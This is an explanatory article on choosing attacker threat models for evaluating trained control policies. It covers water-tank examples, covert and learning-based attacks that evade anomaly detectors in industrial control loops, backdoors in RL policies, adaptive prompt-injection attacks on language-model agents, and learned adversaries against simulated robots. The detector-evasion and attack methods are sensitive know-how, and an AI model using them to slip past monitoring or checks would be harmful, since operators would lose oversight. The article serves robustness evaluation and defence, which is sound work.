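# What attacker to assume when testing a trained control policy

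## What a threat model for a policy has to state

A control policy is a rule that maps what a system observes to the action it takes. Engineers write some policies by hand and train others with machine learning, most often reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives numerical rewards and adjusts its rule to collect more. Trained policies steer robots, play Go and poker, defend computer networks and, as language-model agents, read documents and operate software tools. Someone may want any of these policies to fail, and how well a policy resists an attack depends on the attacker's knowledge, access and resources.

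A threat model states those assumptions in writing. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, define it as the conditions under which a defence should be secure and the exact guarantee it offers. They argue that without a threat model, a claim of robustness is either impossible or trivially easy to refute.

### One policy, one episode

Suppose a controller reads the temperature of a water tank once a minute, in whole degrees, and switches a heater on or off. The water gains one degree per minute with the heater on and loses one with it off. The trained policy turns the heater on if the reading is 60 or lower and off otherwise. The water starts at 60 degrees, and the controller earns a reward of 1 for every minute that ends with the water between 58 and 62. Each minute is a time step, and an episode, or one full run of the task, lasts ten steps. The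 return is the total reward over the episode. With no attacker, the water alternates between 61 and 60, and the return is 10, the maximum.

Real tasks involve chance, so researchers usually score a policy by its expected return, the average over many episodes. The formal definition in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (Li, Panda and Xiang, 2026) also lets a policy choose among actions at random and gives later rewards less weight, but the tank example needs neither.

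Now let someone falsify the thermometer's readings without touching the water.

| What the attacker may do to the readings | Lowest return the attacker can force |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 |
| Falsify any one reading by any amount | 10 |
| Shift every reading by up to 1 degree | 10 |
| Shift every reading by up to 2 degrees | 6 |
| Shift every reading by up to 3 degrees | 2 |

If the attacker can shift the reading by up to 2 degrees, they can keep the heater on at 61 and at 62, and the water reaches 63 at the end of the third minute. The lowest reading the attacker can then show is 61, so the heater goes off and the water falls back to 62. The cycle repeats and spoils four minutes out of ten. With 3 degrees, the attacker can keep the heater on at 63 as well, and the water never comes back into the band. A single false reading does no harm because the policy corrects the error a minute later.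 *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, notes more generally that an attack on a policy may need several steps before its effect shows, which complicates both the attack and its measurement.

All of these are test-time attacks, which take place after training, when the policy is fixed. In the standard version, described in *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* (2022), the attacker alters the policy's observations at every time step, within a limit, but leaves the true state of the environment unchanged. Other attacks tamper with training. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, uses "poisoning" for attacks on the training data, the model's parameters or the learning code. *Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) studies an attacker who corrupts the rewards an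 agent learns from. *TooBadRL* (2025) plants a backdoor that leaves the policy behaving normally until a trigger appears in its observations, when it carries out actions the attacker chose. The attacker needs access during training to plant the backdoor and again at test time to trigger it. Testing the finished policy cannot rule out a backdoor if the tester does not know the trigger.

### Goal, knowledge, access, budget, feedback

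Carlini and colleagues sort an attacker's properties into goals, knowledge and capabilities. For a policy, "capabilities" is too broad a category. A policy acts many times and the attacker may learn between attempts, so it helps to state the attacker's access, budget, feedback and persistence separately.

The attacker's usual goal is to push the victim's return as low as possible, as in *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026). McMahan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning*, let the attacker maximise a reward of its own, which often, but not always, amounts to minimising the victim's return. An attacker who wants to run up the tank owner's fuel bill needs a different attack from one who wants cold water. A thief who wants a language-model agent to forward one email does not care how the rest of the task goes. The attacker's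 score has to match its goal and depend only on what an outsider can see. Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Evaluating Robustness of Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Policy*, have their attacker count only whether the victim completes its task, since an outsider would not have access to the detailed rewards from training.

The common labels for an attacker's knowledge are white-box (the policy's internal parameters), black-box (inputs and outputs only) and grey-box (anything between, such as the architecture without the parameters). These labels are coarse. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) lists architecture, parameters, training algorithm, training data, test-time randomness and permission to send queries as separate things a defender might reveal or withhold. It says a credible threat model must at least let the attacker know the architecture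 and training algorithm and send queries. An attacker without the parameters can also train a substitute policy and develop attacks on it that may also work on the original. According to *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), training a substitute from scratch requires the original training environment, so a threat model should state whether the attacker has the simulator the policy was trained in.

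Access means what the attacker can tamper with, which may be the observations, the state of the environment, the way one state leads to the next, or the rewards. In a competitive game, the attacker may tamper with nothing of the victim's and simply play against it. Zheng and colleagues model this case by giving the attacker control of the opposing player, whose movements the victim sees.

The perturbation budget, usually written epsilon (ε), limits how far the attacker may alter an observation or action. A threat model has to state whether that limit applies to each time step separately, as in *On Robust Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz-Bounded Policy Networks* (2024), or to the whole sequence of alterations, as in the work of Li and colleagues. In the tank example, an attacker allowed 2 degrees per reading brings the return down to 6, but one allowed 2 degrees in total achieves nothing,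 because driving the water out of the band takes an error of 1 degree followed by an error of 2.

An attacker's budget also covers effort. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) lists limits on queries, computation and time, and says they directly affect the result of the evaluation. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) set no limit on computation because they want to know whether a defence works, not how long it takes to break. In their view, a defence that a cluster of graphics processors can break within a day does not offer the kind of security that cryptography does. A limit on queries is easier to justify, because an operator can count queries and cut a user off but cannot control how much an attacker computes on a copy of the policy.

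Feedback is what the attacker learns from each attempt. Nasr and colleagues distinguish an attacker who sees the model's internals, one who sees its output scores, and one who sees only the final output. An attacker with feedback can use the result of one attempt to improve the next. In practice, this makes adaptive attacks, which are designed or optimised against the particular policy and defence, much more successful than static attacks, which are fixed in advance. Against two defences that try to stop language-model agents from obeying planted instructions, the static attacks of a standard benchmark succeeded as rarely as 1% of the time, while an adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time.

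### Three kinds of persistence

NIST Special Publication 800-39 defines an *advanced persistent threat* as an adversary with sophisticated expertise and significant resources who attacks by several routes, including cyber, physical and deceptive ones. This adversary "pursues its objectives repeatedly over an extended period of time", "adapts to defenders' efforts to resist it", and is determined to keep up the level of interaction that its objectives require. NIST wrote this definition for organisations' computer networks. A policy runs in time steps and episodes, so "persistent" can mean three different things when applied to its attacker.

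An attacker may act at every time step of an episode. In the tank example, a false reading every minute can reduce the return to 2, even though any single false reading is harmless.

An attacker may instead retry over many episodes. The natural measure is then success within k attempts, the share of targets on which at least one of k attempts works. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, this chance is 1 − (1 − p)^k, so an attack that works 1% of the time succeeds within 100 attempts about 63% of the time. If attempts are not independent, the true chance can be lower or higher. Retrying adds nothing when the attacker repeats the same move from the same starting point against a policy with no randomness, because the result is the same every time. An attacker who learns from failures has a higher chance than the formula gives. For example, an attacker who fails by raising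 every reading at the tank by 2 degrees needs only one more episode to discover that lowering them works.

Or the attacker may attack again after each repair. Suppose the owner notices the falsified low readings and changes the rule so that the heater comes on only at 59 or below. Lowering every reading by 2 degrees no longer does any harm. But raising every reading by 2 degrees, which was harmless before, now keeps the heater off too long. The water sinks to 57 and the return falls to 6, so the worst case is as bad as it was before the repair. An evaluator who repeats only the old attack will miss this and record the repair as a complete success.

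### Worst-case return and its two bounds

Write J(π, a) for the expected return of policy π when attacker a is at work, and A for the set of attackers that the threat model allows. The worst-case return is

W(π, A) = min J(π, a), over all a in A.

The attacker who reaches this minimum is the best response to π. The attacker chooses how to attack after the policy is fixed. For an attacker with k attempts, J can be the lowest return among k episodes.

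Enlarging A can only lower W or leave it unchanged, because the most damaging attacker in A is still available in the larger set. Extra knowledge, a larger epsilon and more attempts all enlarge the set. A good score against a weak attacker therefore gives an upper bound on the score against a strong one, but no lower bound.

The same reasoning applies to any attack that an evaluator finds. Its J is one of the values over which the minimum is taken, so it is an upper bound on W, and the true worst case may be much lower. For the original tank policy with a limit of 2 degrees per reading, W is 6, but raising every reading leaves the return at 10. Reversing the heater's setting whenever the limit permits also leaves it at 10, because the water then moves between 58 and 59, inside the band. This second attack causes the largest change in the policy's output at each step, whatever that does to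 the reward. *On Robust Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz-Bounded Policy Networks* reports that this is a common substitute when the attacker cannot solve for the lowest reward directly.

A better method is to train the attacker. McMahan and colleagues show that when the victim is fixed, it becomes part of the attacker's environment, and the attacker faces an ordinary sequential decision problem, which reinforcement learning is designed to solve. Learned attackers on simulated robots rely on this result. With large neural networks, however, training isn't guaranteed to find the best response, so the result is still only an upper bound.

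A lower bound takes a proof that no attacker in A can push the return below some value L. For the tank this is easy. The water moves one degree a minute and starts three steps away from the nearest temperature outside the band, so the first two minutes are safe and the return is at least 2, however false the readings. Putting the two together gives

L ≤ W(π, A) ≤ J(π, a), for any a in A.

For the evaluator who only tried raising the readings, this gives 2 ≤ W ≤ 10, and the width of that interval measures how much uncertainty about W remains. *CROP* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2021) computes such lower bounds, called certificates, for neural-network policies. In a small environment with a finite list of states, robust policy evaluation can close the gap by calculating the worst-case value exactly. *Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning* uses this procedure on the attacker's side.

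Both bounds concern an average, which can be good even if the policy occasionally fails badly. Li and colleagues therefore bound a different quantity, (1/β) log E[exp(β × return)] with β negative. For β near zero, this is roughly the mean return minus |β|/2 times the variance, so a policy that occasionally fails badly scores lower than a steadier one with the same mean.

### Known and unknown attacks

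A known attack is one that appeared in the policy's training or that its designers prepared for, either individually or as a type. An unknown attack is of a type that neither the training nor the designers covered. Whether an attack is known depends on how the policy was trained, so the same attack can be known for one policy and unknown for another until the owner retrains the second policy on it. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) built a test for image classifiers from attacks absent from training, four of them newly invented, and found that existing defences gave little protection (*Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*). The same definition applies to control policies, although the paper tested only image classifiers.

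A new attack within a prepared type is one that training aimed to cover, but that the policy never encountered in training or never learned to resist. A new type of attack is outside what training aimed to cover. If the tank's designers trained for thermometer errors of up to 2 degrees, an untried sequence of such errors is a new attack within the type, while delaying the readings or opening a drain is a new type. An error of 3 degrees fits neither description, because it uses the familiar mechanism but exceeds the limit. An evaluator should report it as a familiar mechanism used beyond the trained limit.

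A new attack can do serious damage even when it is of a type the policy was trained to resist. Zheng and colleagues attacked simulated robots that had been trained to withstand small alterations to their observations. The new attack also used only small alterations, but it was found by a search that rewarded the attacker for exploring situations it had not yet reached. Performance fell by 34% to 54% across four tasks. One walking robot had learned to keep its body low for stability, and the attack made it lean forward until it fell.

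A proof that covers the whole prepared set applies to every attack in that set, including new ones, but not to attacks outside it. Testing with only the training attacks covers much less. Carlini and colleagues warn that such testing probably overstates robustness, even if the training attack was once the strongest available, because training may have fitted the defence to that particular attack.

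### Kerckhoffs's principle

Security engineers assume by default that the attacker knows the system's design. This assumption goes back to Kerckhoffs's *La cryptographie militaire*, an 1883 article on army ciphers that set six requirements for a good system. The second is that the system must not depend on secrecy, so that "it may without inconvenience fall into enemy hands" (translation reprinted in Gantmann and Akhawe, *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*).

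Kerckhoffs's reason was that many people hold an army's cipher, and even if they are all honest, any battle that one of them takes part in may expose it. He used "the secret part" to mean the tables, codebooks and machines, and not the key, which the correspondents had to be able to change at will. *Invitation to Cybersecurity* lists mistakes, espionage, capture and reverse engineering as the modern ways a design becomes known. A policy that ships inside every unit of a product is exposed to at least capture and reverse engineering.

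A defender may still keep something secret, but Carlini and colleagues say it should be easy to replace and impossible to extract through queries. Random numbers that the policy draws afresh on each run meet both conditions. The policy's parameters hardly do, since replacing them means retraining and every visible action reveals something about them.

*Constrained Black-Box Attacks* objects that complete knowledge of a deployed policy is impractical for a real attacker. That is often true, but the white-box assumption is still useful because a white-box attacker can do anything a black-box attacker with the same access and budget can do. A proof that a policy is robust to the white-box attacker therefore also holds for the black-box attacker. However, a successful white-box attack does not show that a black-box attacker would find it.

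Kerckhoffs's principle is about what the attacker knows, but researchers sometimes use it to justify other assumptions. Nasr and colleagues cite Kerckhoffs for an attacker with ample computing power, which his original text gives some support. He rejected the view that a cipher need only hold for three or four hours, partly because whoever breaks one message can at once read every later message in the same key. Wu and colleagues invoke the principle for an attacker who alters every observation, which is harder to justify from a worry about captured codebooks. Assumptions about persistence and access need separate justification based on the system under test, because an attacker who has the tank's complete design still has to get at the thermometer every minute.

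## Industrial control loops: an attacker who reads, alters and learns the system

Control engineers had formal models of attackers before 2013, when researchers showed that tiny changes to an image could fool a deep neural network. Power grids, waterworks and factories send measurements and commands over networks, and an attacker who falsifies those messages can do physical damage. *Quantifying Security for Networked Control Systems* (Anand, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, cites a blackout in Ukraine and a release of sewage in Australia. Engineers derive most of the controllers in this literature from equations rather than training them, which limits how much of the work applies to trained policies.

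### A feedback loop with an alarm

A feedback loop consists of a physical process (the plant), sensors that measure it, and a controller that turns the measurements into commands for pumps, valves or heaters. The water tank with its heater is one example. Industrial loops often also include an anomaly detector. It receives the readings that reach the controller and the commands that leave it, and uses a model of the plant to predict each reading. The difference between the reading and the prediction is the residual. Because of noise, the residual is rarely zero even when nothing is wrong, so the detector raises an alarm only when the residual passes a threshold.

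Suppose the tank's owner installs a detector. It predicts each reading by taking the last reported temperature and adding a degree if the heater was on or subtracting one if it was off, and it raises an alarm if the actual reading is 2 or more degrees away from the prediction. Lowering the readings by 2 degrees all at once sets off the alarm. But if the attacker lowers one reading by 1 degree and all later readings by 2, no reading is more than 1 degree away from its prediction, so there is no alarm, and the return still falls from 10 to 6.

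An attack is stealthy if the residual stays below the threshold throughout. Stealth limits how implausible a false reading may be, while a perturbation budget limits how large the change may be. Requiring stealth rules out some attacks and can make a policy look more robust, so an evaluator should require it only if the real system has a detector and someone who acts on its alarms.

### Knowledge, reading and altering

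Teixeira, Shames and colleagues (2012), in *A Secure Control Framework for Resource-Limited Adversaries*, describe an attacker by three separate quantities, which they draw as the axes of a space. The first axis is what the attacker knows beforehand about the plant, the controller and the detector. The second, which they call disclosure resources, is the set of signals the attacker can read during the attack. The third, disruption resources, is what the attacker can alter, including signals and the plant itself. They write the attacker's own policy as

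a_k = g(K, I_k),

where a_k is the alteration at time step k, K is the attacker's prior knowledge, and I_k is the record of readings and commands collected so far. The attacker's disruption resources determine which parts of the system a_k can affect.

A replay attacker records readings during normal operation and later plays them back to the controller while doing something harmful to the plant. Recording the readings requires no knowledge of how the plant works. An attacker can instead inject false data. In one version, bias injection, the attacker adds a constant error, introducing it slowly enough that the residual stays small. In a zero-dynamics attack, the attacker sends false commands whose effects cancel out in every measured quantity while an unmeasured quantity drifts further and further.

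The covert attack, which Roy Smith proposed in 2011, takes the most resources. The attacker alters the commands, uses a model of the plant to calculate how this will change the readings, and subtracts that change from them. In the tank, the attacker could leave the heater on for the whole episode and show the controller readings that alternate between 61 and 60 degrees. The water would reach 70 degrees and the return would fall to 2, yet every reading would match the prediction exactly. According to Anand and colleagues, no detector can catch a covert attacker who knows the system completely and has access to both the sensor and command channels.

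Teixeira and colleagues staged four attacks on a laboratory rig of four connected water tanks, with two pumps, two sensors and a controller that communicated over a wireless network. The attacker tried to make a tank overflow or run dry without setting off the alarm.

| Attack | Prior knowledge | Signals read | What the attacker alters | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of service | None | None | Blocks 90% of the messages from both sensors | Little change in the water levels, no alarm |
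| Replay | Layout of the tanks | One sensor | That sensor, and a tap on one tank | Tank emptied, no alarm |
| Bias injection | Long-run response of the loop and detector to a constant error | None | One pump command and one sensor | Tank overflowed after about 155 seconds, no alarm |
| Zero-dynamics | Exact model of the plant | None | Both pump commands | Tank emptied after about 25 seconds, alarm afterwards |
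| Covert | Plant, controller and detector | All | All sensors and commands | Not staged |

The replay attacker needed the layout of the tanks only to choose a theft that would show up on no sensor except the falsified one. The attacker started the replay 10 seconds before opening the tap, closed the tap about 80 seconds later, and continued the replay for another 100 seconds until the water levels had recovered. An attacker who wants to cause damage once needs to stay hidden only until the damage is done. In the zero-dynamics attack, the alarm went off only after the tank was empty, when a pump reached its limit and the plant stopped behaving as the attacker's equations predicted.

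Teixeira and colleagues show one run of each attack, with an alarm threshold chosen for illustration, so their results do not give detection rates. But the experiment does show that an attacker can make up for lacking one resource by using another. The replay attacker knew almost nothing about the plant's equations and relied on reading a sensor, while the bias attacker read nothing and relied on limited knowledge of how the loop responds. Labels such as white-box and black-box cover only the first axis, knowledge of the system, so they would not distinguish a replay attacker from one who can only block messages.

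### Learning the plant by watching it

A covert attacker needs an accurate model of the plant. *Intelligent Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems and Critical Infrastructures* (2025) notes that Smith's original proposal included no way to learn one. Later attacks add system identification, in which the attacker estimates the plant's equations from its recorded inputs and outputs.

Khojasteh, Khina and colleagues (2018), in *Learning-based Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems*, worked out how long an attacker has to watch. Their simplest plant has a single state x, which changes according to

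x_{k+1} = θ·x_k + u_k + w_k,

where u is the controller's command, w is random noise and θ is a fixed number. The attacker knows the form of the equation and the distribution of the noise, but not θ. For L time steps they only read the states and commands. (L is a length of time here, not a lower bound on the return.) They then estimate θ by least squares, which means choosing the value that best fits the recorded steps.

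After that the attacker takes over both channels, sending harmful commands to the plant and simulated readings to the controller. The attacker's simulation uses the estimated θ, responds to the controller's real commands and includes fresh noise, so it behaves like the plant except for the error in θ.

The detector knows the true θ. At each step it subtracts θ times the last reading, and the last command, from the new reading. In normal operation, only noise with a known variance remains. During the attack, the remainder also contains the error in the attacker's estimate multiplied by the last false reading. Over a long test, the average squared remainder therefore exceeds the noise variance by

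(estimation error)² / β,

where 1/β is the average squared size of the false readings. The detector raises an alarm if the average is more than δ away from the noise variance, so the attacker stays hidden if the estimation error is smaller than √(δβ). Khojasteh and colleagues prove that, in the limit of a long test, the chance of this is at least

1 − 2/(1 + δβ)^(L/2).

With δ = 0.1 and β = 1.1, the values in one of the paper's examples, an attacker has at least a 30% chance of staying hidden after watching for 20 steps, at least 75% after 40 steps, and at least 99% after 100. The formula gives no guarantee for 13 steps or fewer, but the attacker may still succeed.

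In simulation, an attacker who learned for 8 steps succeeded more often than a replay attacker with a 20-step recording. This is probably because a replay attacker who loops a short recording repeats the same few noise values, while the learning attacker generates new noise at every step. If the repeated values happen to have an unusual variance, a longer test will not average it out. Learning also did better on a plant with two linked states, where 40 steps of learning beat a 50-step recording. It did better again on a nonlinear plant, where the learning attacker used a more flexible statistical method and both attackers had 100 steps.

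A threat model that grants the attacker "no initial knowledge" may therefore rule out very little. It limits only what the attacker knows at the start, and an attacker with read access can keep learning by watching, without disturbing anything a detector could notice. *Data-driven control of network systems* (2025) uses the same reasoning to justify an attacker who has clean data from the plant and uses it to design the best possible attack. The attacker can collect that data by listening for a while without injecting anything. The assumption is informative only if the threat model also states which signals the attacker can read and for how long.

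An attacker cannot always learn the system this quickly by watching. The attacker in the main result already knew the form of the equation and had only one number to estimate. With several linked states, some sequences of commands never reveal the whole plant. Khojasteh and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the attacker's success rate, which depends on how much information about θ the observed signals carry. In their numerical comparison, this limit is well above the guaranteed success rate.

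An attacker learns slowly from a plant that spends most of its time in a steady state, according to *Gradient-Based Defensive Poisoning Against System Identification Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026). Injecting test signals speeds up the learning but risks detection. In *Iterative Behavioral Identification for Covert Misappropriation Attacks*, Mattos, Bhaya and colleagues (2026) keep those signals small enough to stay under the detector's threshold. In simulations of an electric motor, their attacker identified the plant completely and then steered it without triggering an alarm, although the simulations contained no noise. *Covert System Identification Under Timing Constraints* (2026) examines whether the strict timing of an industrial network could expose the attacker during this learning stage, before any attack on the plant begins.

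### Countermeasures and their costs

The standard defence against replay is a watermark, a small random signal that the controller adds to its commands. Replayed readings can be detected because they reflect an old watermark instead of the current one. This defence fails against the attacker described by Khojasteh and colleagues, who reads the watermarked commands and feeds them into the simulation, so the simulated readings reflect the current watermark.

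They propose adding a signal for a different purpose, to make the plant harder to learn. In their simulations, stronger signals lowered the attacker's success rate for the same L. However, the success rate still rose with L, and one signal also worsened control performance, measured by deviations from the target and the effort spent on commands. They also warn that strong noise can help some learning algorithms by making the plant's response easier to see, so the defender has to design the signal carefully.

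Rangi, Khojasteh and Franceschetti (2020), in *Learning-based attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems*, explain the benefit in another way. Stronger commands produce larger false readings, and larger readings magnify whatever error remains in the attacker's estimate. They derive a price for both sides. The attacker's watching time has to grow in proportion to the time they want to stay hidden. For the defender, under a condition on how the controller responds to false readings, the average energy of the commands has to be at least about

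2σ² log(1/ε) / (estimation error² × D),

where σ² is the noise variance, D is the time within which the defender wants to detect the attack, and a smaller ε (not a perturbation budget here) means greater confidence. If the attacker halves the estimation error, the minimum energy quadruples. The defender does not know when the watching ended, so they have to keep spending this energy at every step, even if there is no attacker.

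A seemingly easier option is to lower the alarm threshold. In the tank, an alarm at a 1-degree discrepancy would catch the attacker who introduces the error in two steps, but a noisy thermometer would also trigger false alarms. Anand and colleagues describe the same trade-off between damage and false alarms in industrial systems. They also cover a defence that scrambles the readings with a secret filter at the sensor and reverses the filter at the controller. Some designs switch between filters so that an attacker cannot learn them. This defence fits Kerckhoffs's principle because the secret is easy to replace.

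### Why the field assumes full knowledge

Much of the literature that Anand and colleagues review assumes an attacker with complete knowledge of the plant, the controller, the detector and the alarm threshold. They call this a "useful worst-case benchmark" and adopt it themselves, but they also write that a setup in which both sides know everything is "far from reality". A guarantee proved against this attacker also holds against less informed ones with the same access, including one who learns the plant over several months.

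A covert attacker with full knowledge and access to every channel can do damage without any upper bound, so the benchmark cannot show which of two controllers is safer unless something else limits the attacker. Many studies therefore let the attacker falsify either the sensors or the commands, but not both. Others count how many channels an attacker would need. In one example from the review, which uses a standard test model of a power network, an attacker who has taken over one generator needs two to six more actuators, depending on the generator, to stay perfectly hidden. These studies assume the attacker knows a great deal about the system, then measure how much protection comes from restricting access.

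Designing only for the worst case can also make a system worse at its job. If a plant is stable without control, one solution to the design problem is a controller that ignores its sensors, which protects it from false readings but also prevents it from responding to true ones. Researchers add further constraints to rule this solution out.

Anand and colleagues sort the alternatives by who knows the plant exactly. They call it optimistic to assume that only the operator does. Khojasteh and colleagues make this assumption, arguing that the operator has had much longer to tune the controller. Anand and colleagues call it realistic to assume that neither side knows the plant exactly, in which case the operator may mistake the effects of an attack for errors in their own model.

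### From designed controllers to trained policies

The controller on the four-tank rig came from a standard design method applied to linear equations. The main results of Khojasteh and colleagues, and those of Rangi and colleagues, assume a controller that knows the plant's equations exactly. *Data-driven control of network systems* comes closer to a trained policy because it calculates its controller from recorded data, but that controller is still a feedback formula designed to keep the plant stable, not a policy learned by trial and error.

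The three axes and the logic of the covert attack also apply to trained policies. The attacker has to imitate the plant, not the controller, so how the controller chooses its commands doesn't matter. The guaranteed success rate that Khojasteh and colleagues derive for the attack holds for almost any control policy, provided that the plant is linear and the average squared size of the false readings converges. A neural network controlling such a plant would be no safer than a simple formula. Against this attacker, training the policy better is no substitute for protecting the channels or improving the detector.

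Detection is harder to carry over to a trained policy. The detectors in these studies rely on an accurate model of the plant, and people often train a policy because they lack one. Khojasteh and colleagues discuss a controller that must learn the plant while an attacker learns it too. Such a controller would benefit from signals that speed up its own learning and slow down the attacker's, but they leave the design of these signals open. Anand and colleagues list related open questions for controllers built from data, including how to build a detector when none of the available data is certain to be free of attacks.

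Khazraei, Hallyburton and colleagues (2021) train the attacker rather than the controller in *Learning-Based Vulnerability Analysis of Cyber-Physical Systems*. Their neural networks falsify the sensor readings of a simulated inverted pendulum, self-driving cars and drones, all with conventional controllers and detectors. The attacker trains in advance on a copy or model of the system. During the attack, one version sees the sensor readings and the controller's internal estimate of the plant's state, while the other sees only the readings. With long enough training, the first version did only slightly better on average, so hiding this estimate gave little protection.

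These attacks also show a limitation of perturbation budgets, which cap how far each false reading can be from the true one. To hide that a pendulum is falling, an attacker has to send readings that get further from the true ones as it falls. Khazraei and colleagues find that stealthy attacks on such unstable plants have to grow over time and may have no upper limit, even though each new reading looks plausible given the last. Tests of neural-network controllers usually use a fixed cap, which excludes this attack once the difference exceeds it.

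## Simulated robots fed false sensor readings

Much of the research on attacking trained policies uses the same few robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, including the one-legged Hopper, the two-legged Walker2d, the flat runner HalfCheetah and the four-legged Ant. The policy is a neural network that, at every time step, turns a list of numbers describing the robot's joints and body into motor commands. The robot earns reward mainly by moving forward. These simulations have no alarm and no operator, so the main limit on the attacker is a perturbation budget.

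### True state and observed state

Researchers usually describe a reinforcement-learning task as a Markov decision process: a set of states, a set of actions, the rewards, and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, use an extension from 2020, the state-adversarial Markov decision process. It adds a set B(s) for each true state s, containing every state that the attacker may show the policy instead of s. Each time step then has four stages:

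1. The environment is in state s, and the attacker sees it.
2. The attacker picks a false state ŝ from B(s) and shows it to the policy.
3. The policy chooses an action for ŝ.
4. The environment applies that action to s, which determines the reward and the next state s′.

For the robots, B(s) contains every list in which no number differs from the true one by more than ε. Zhang and colleagues set ε at 0.05 for Walker2d, 0.075 for Hopper, and 0.15 for HalfCheetah and Ant. The limit applies to each time step separately.

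This attacker can read and alter every sensor at every step. Unlike the attackers of industrial plants, they can also push a reading up by ε at one step and down by ε at the next, which a detector that compares successive readings might catch. But they cannot alter the motors or the floor. Zhang and colleagues warn that "robust reinforcement learning" often means robustness to changes in the environment itself, such as a heavier robot or a more slippery surface. A policy that its designers call robust may therefore never have received a false reading.

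### Why the strongest attack is a learning problem

Zhang and colleagues explain the attack with a small grid. A robot starts in one cell and earns +1 for reaching a target, which ends the game, and −1 each time it enters a trap. The policy is a table with one move for each cell, not a neural network. With no attacker, the robot walks to the target. The attacker may report any of the four neighbouring cells instead of the robot's real position.

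Suppose the robot is just left of a trap. The table lists "up" for that cell and "right" for the cell below. If the attacker reports that the robot is in the cell below, the robot goes right, into the trap. The attacker cannot move the robot directly, but because the table never changes, the attacker can choose any move it lists for a nearby cell by reporting that cell.

The attacker therefore faces a Markov decision process of their own, an instance of the general result by McMahan and colleagues. The states are the robot's true positions, the attacker's actions are the reports, and the attacker's reward is the policy's reward with the sign reversed. The chance of moving from s to s′ after the report ŝ is

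p̂(s′ | s, ŝ) = Σ π(a | ŝ) · p(s′ | s, a), summed over all actions a,

where π(a | ŝ) is the probability that the policy takes action a when it sees ŝ, and p is the environment's own rule. A large penalty for any report outside B(s) keeps the attacker within the budget. The best policy for this new process is the strongest attack on the old one. On the grid, standard methods can solve it, and the resulting attacker sends the robot into a trap again and again, so its total reward falls without limit.

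The grid also shows that a policy can be fragile without any flaw in a neural network. Zhang and colleagues distinguish two weaknesses. A network may misread an input that has barely changed, as image classifiers do, or the policy may have chosen a route on which small mistakes have serious consequences. In the second case, even a perfect reading of the false input leads to a bad result.

A robot has too many possible states to compute the best attack exactly, so Zhang and colleagues train a second neural network as the attacker. It sees the true state and outputs a shift for every sensor reading, and the program limits the size of each shift to at most ε. They train the attacker with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a common reinforcement-learning algorithm they also use to train the robots' policies. The attacker doesn't need access to the policy's parameters, but it must run the policy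 in its environment for millions of steps and see the reward.

### Maximising one error or planning an episode

Older attacks require no training and take little compute. At each time step, they search for the false observation that does the most harm by some immediate measure, such as how much it changes the policy's action or how far it lowers the probability of the policy's preferred action. They do not account for effects on later steps.

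*Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) proves that four common types of one-step attack can each miss the strongest attack. One of the proofs uses a task with two forks, described here with illustrative numbers. At the first fork, the policy can take a guaranteed reward of 6 or go on to the second, where it can take 10 or 0. It goes on with a probability of 80% and then picks the 10 with a probability of 90%, so its expected return is 8.4. The attacker can move either probability by up to 50 percentage points.

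A one-step attacker makes the better action less likely at both forks. The policy goes on only 30% of the time and then picks the action worth 10 only 40% of the time, so the expected return is 5.4. A planning attacker knows that their interference will reduce the value of the second fork to 4, so at the first fork they encourage the policy to go on, which would normally be the better action. The policy then always goes on, and the expected return falls to 4.

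The difference is largest when a harmless-looking action leads to a situation where a later mistake has serious consequences. The heater-reversing attack on the water tank also used only one-step lookahead.

### Six attacks on the same two agents

Zhang and colleagues tested each agent with six kinds of attack:

- Random noise shifts each sensor by a random amount within the budget.
- The critic attack uses the value estimates left over from the agent's own training to push it towards states or actions that look bad.
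- The snooping attack trains an imitation of the policy on 100 recorded episodes, works out false observations against the imitation, and shows them to the real policy.
- The maximal action difference attack picks the observation that changes the policy's action most.
- Robust Sarsa trains a new estimate of how good each action is for this policy and steers the policy towards bad ones. Zhang and colleagues trained 30 versions per agent and kept the most damaging.
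- The learned attack is the trained network described above. They trained 100 to 200 attackers per agent, each with different settings, and again kept the most damaging.

Reinforcement learning results vary a lot from run to run, so they trained 21 agents with each method and reported the one with median robustness. Each score is an average over 50 episodes.

The table compares two Ant agents. The ordinary one was trained with PPO, without accounting for attacks. The hardened one was trained with SA-PPO, a 2020 method that adds a penalty during training if a small change in the observation would change the action a lot.

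| Attack on Ant (ε = 0.15) | Ordinary agent | Hardened agent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5687 | 4292 |
| Random noise | 5261 | 4986 |
| Critic | 4934 | 4805 |
| Snooping | 3668 | 4079 |
| Maximal action difference | 1759 | 4662 |
| Robust Sarsa | 268 | 3412 |
| Learned | −872 | 2511 |

The ordinary agent scores higher than the hardened agent under random noise, 5261 to 4986. Under the learned attacker, the ordinary agent scores −872 because the attacker makes it walk backwards, while the hardened agent still scores 2511. An evaluator who tested only with noise would have picked the wrong agent for any setting where someone might tamper with the sensors.

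The lead under random noise is small compared with the variation between episodes (standard deviations of 1005 and 452), so an evaluator might call that test a tie. The same reversal occurs by a wider margin on HalfCheetah, where the ordinary agent leads 5486 to 3619 under noise but trails −660 to 3028 under the learned attacker. On Hopper and Walker2d the hardened agent leads in both tests. The random noise test therefore ranked the agents wrongly in two of the four tasks, and an evaluator could not have identified which two from its results alone.

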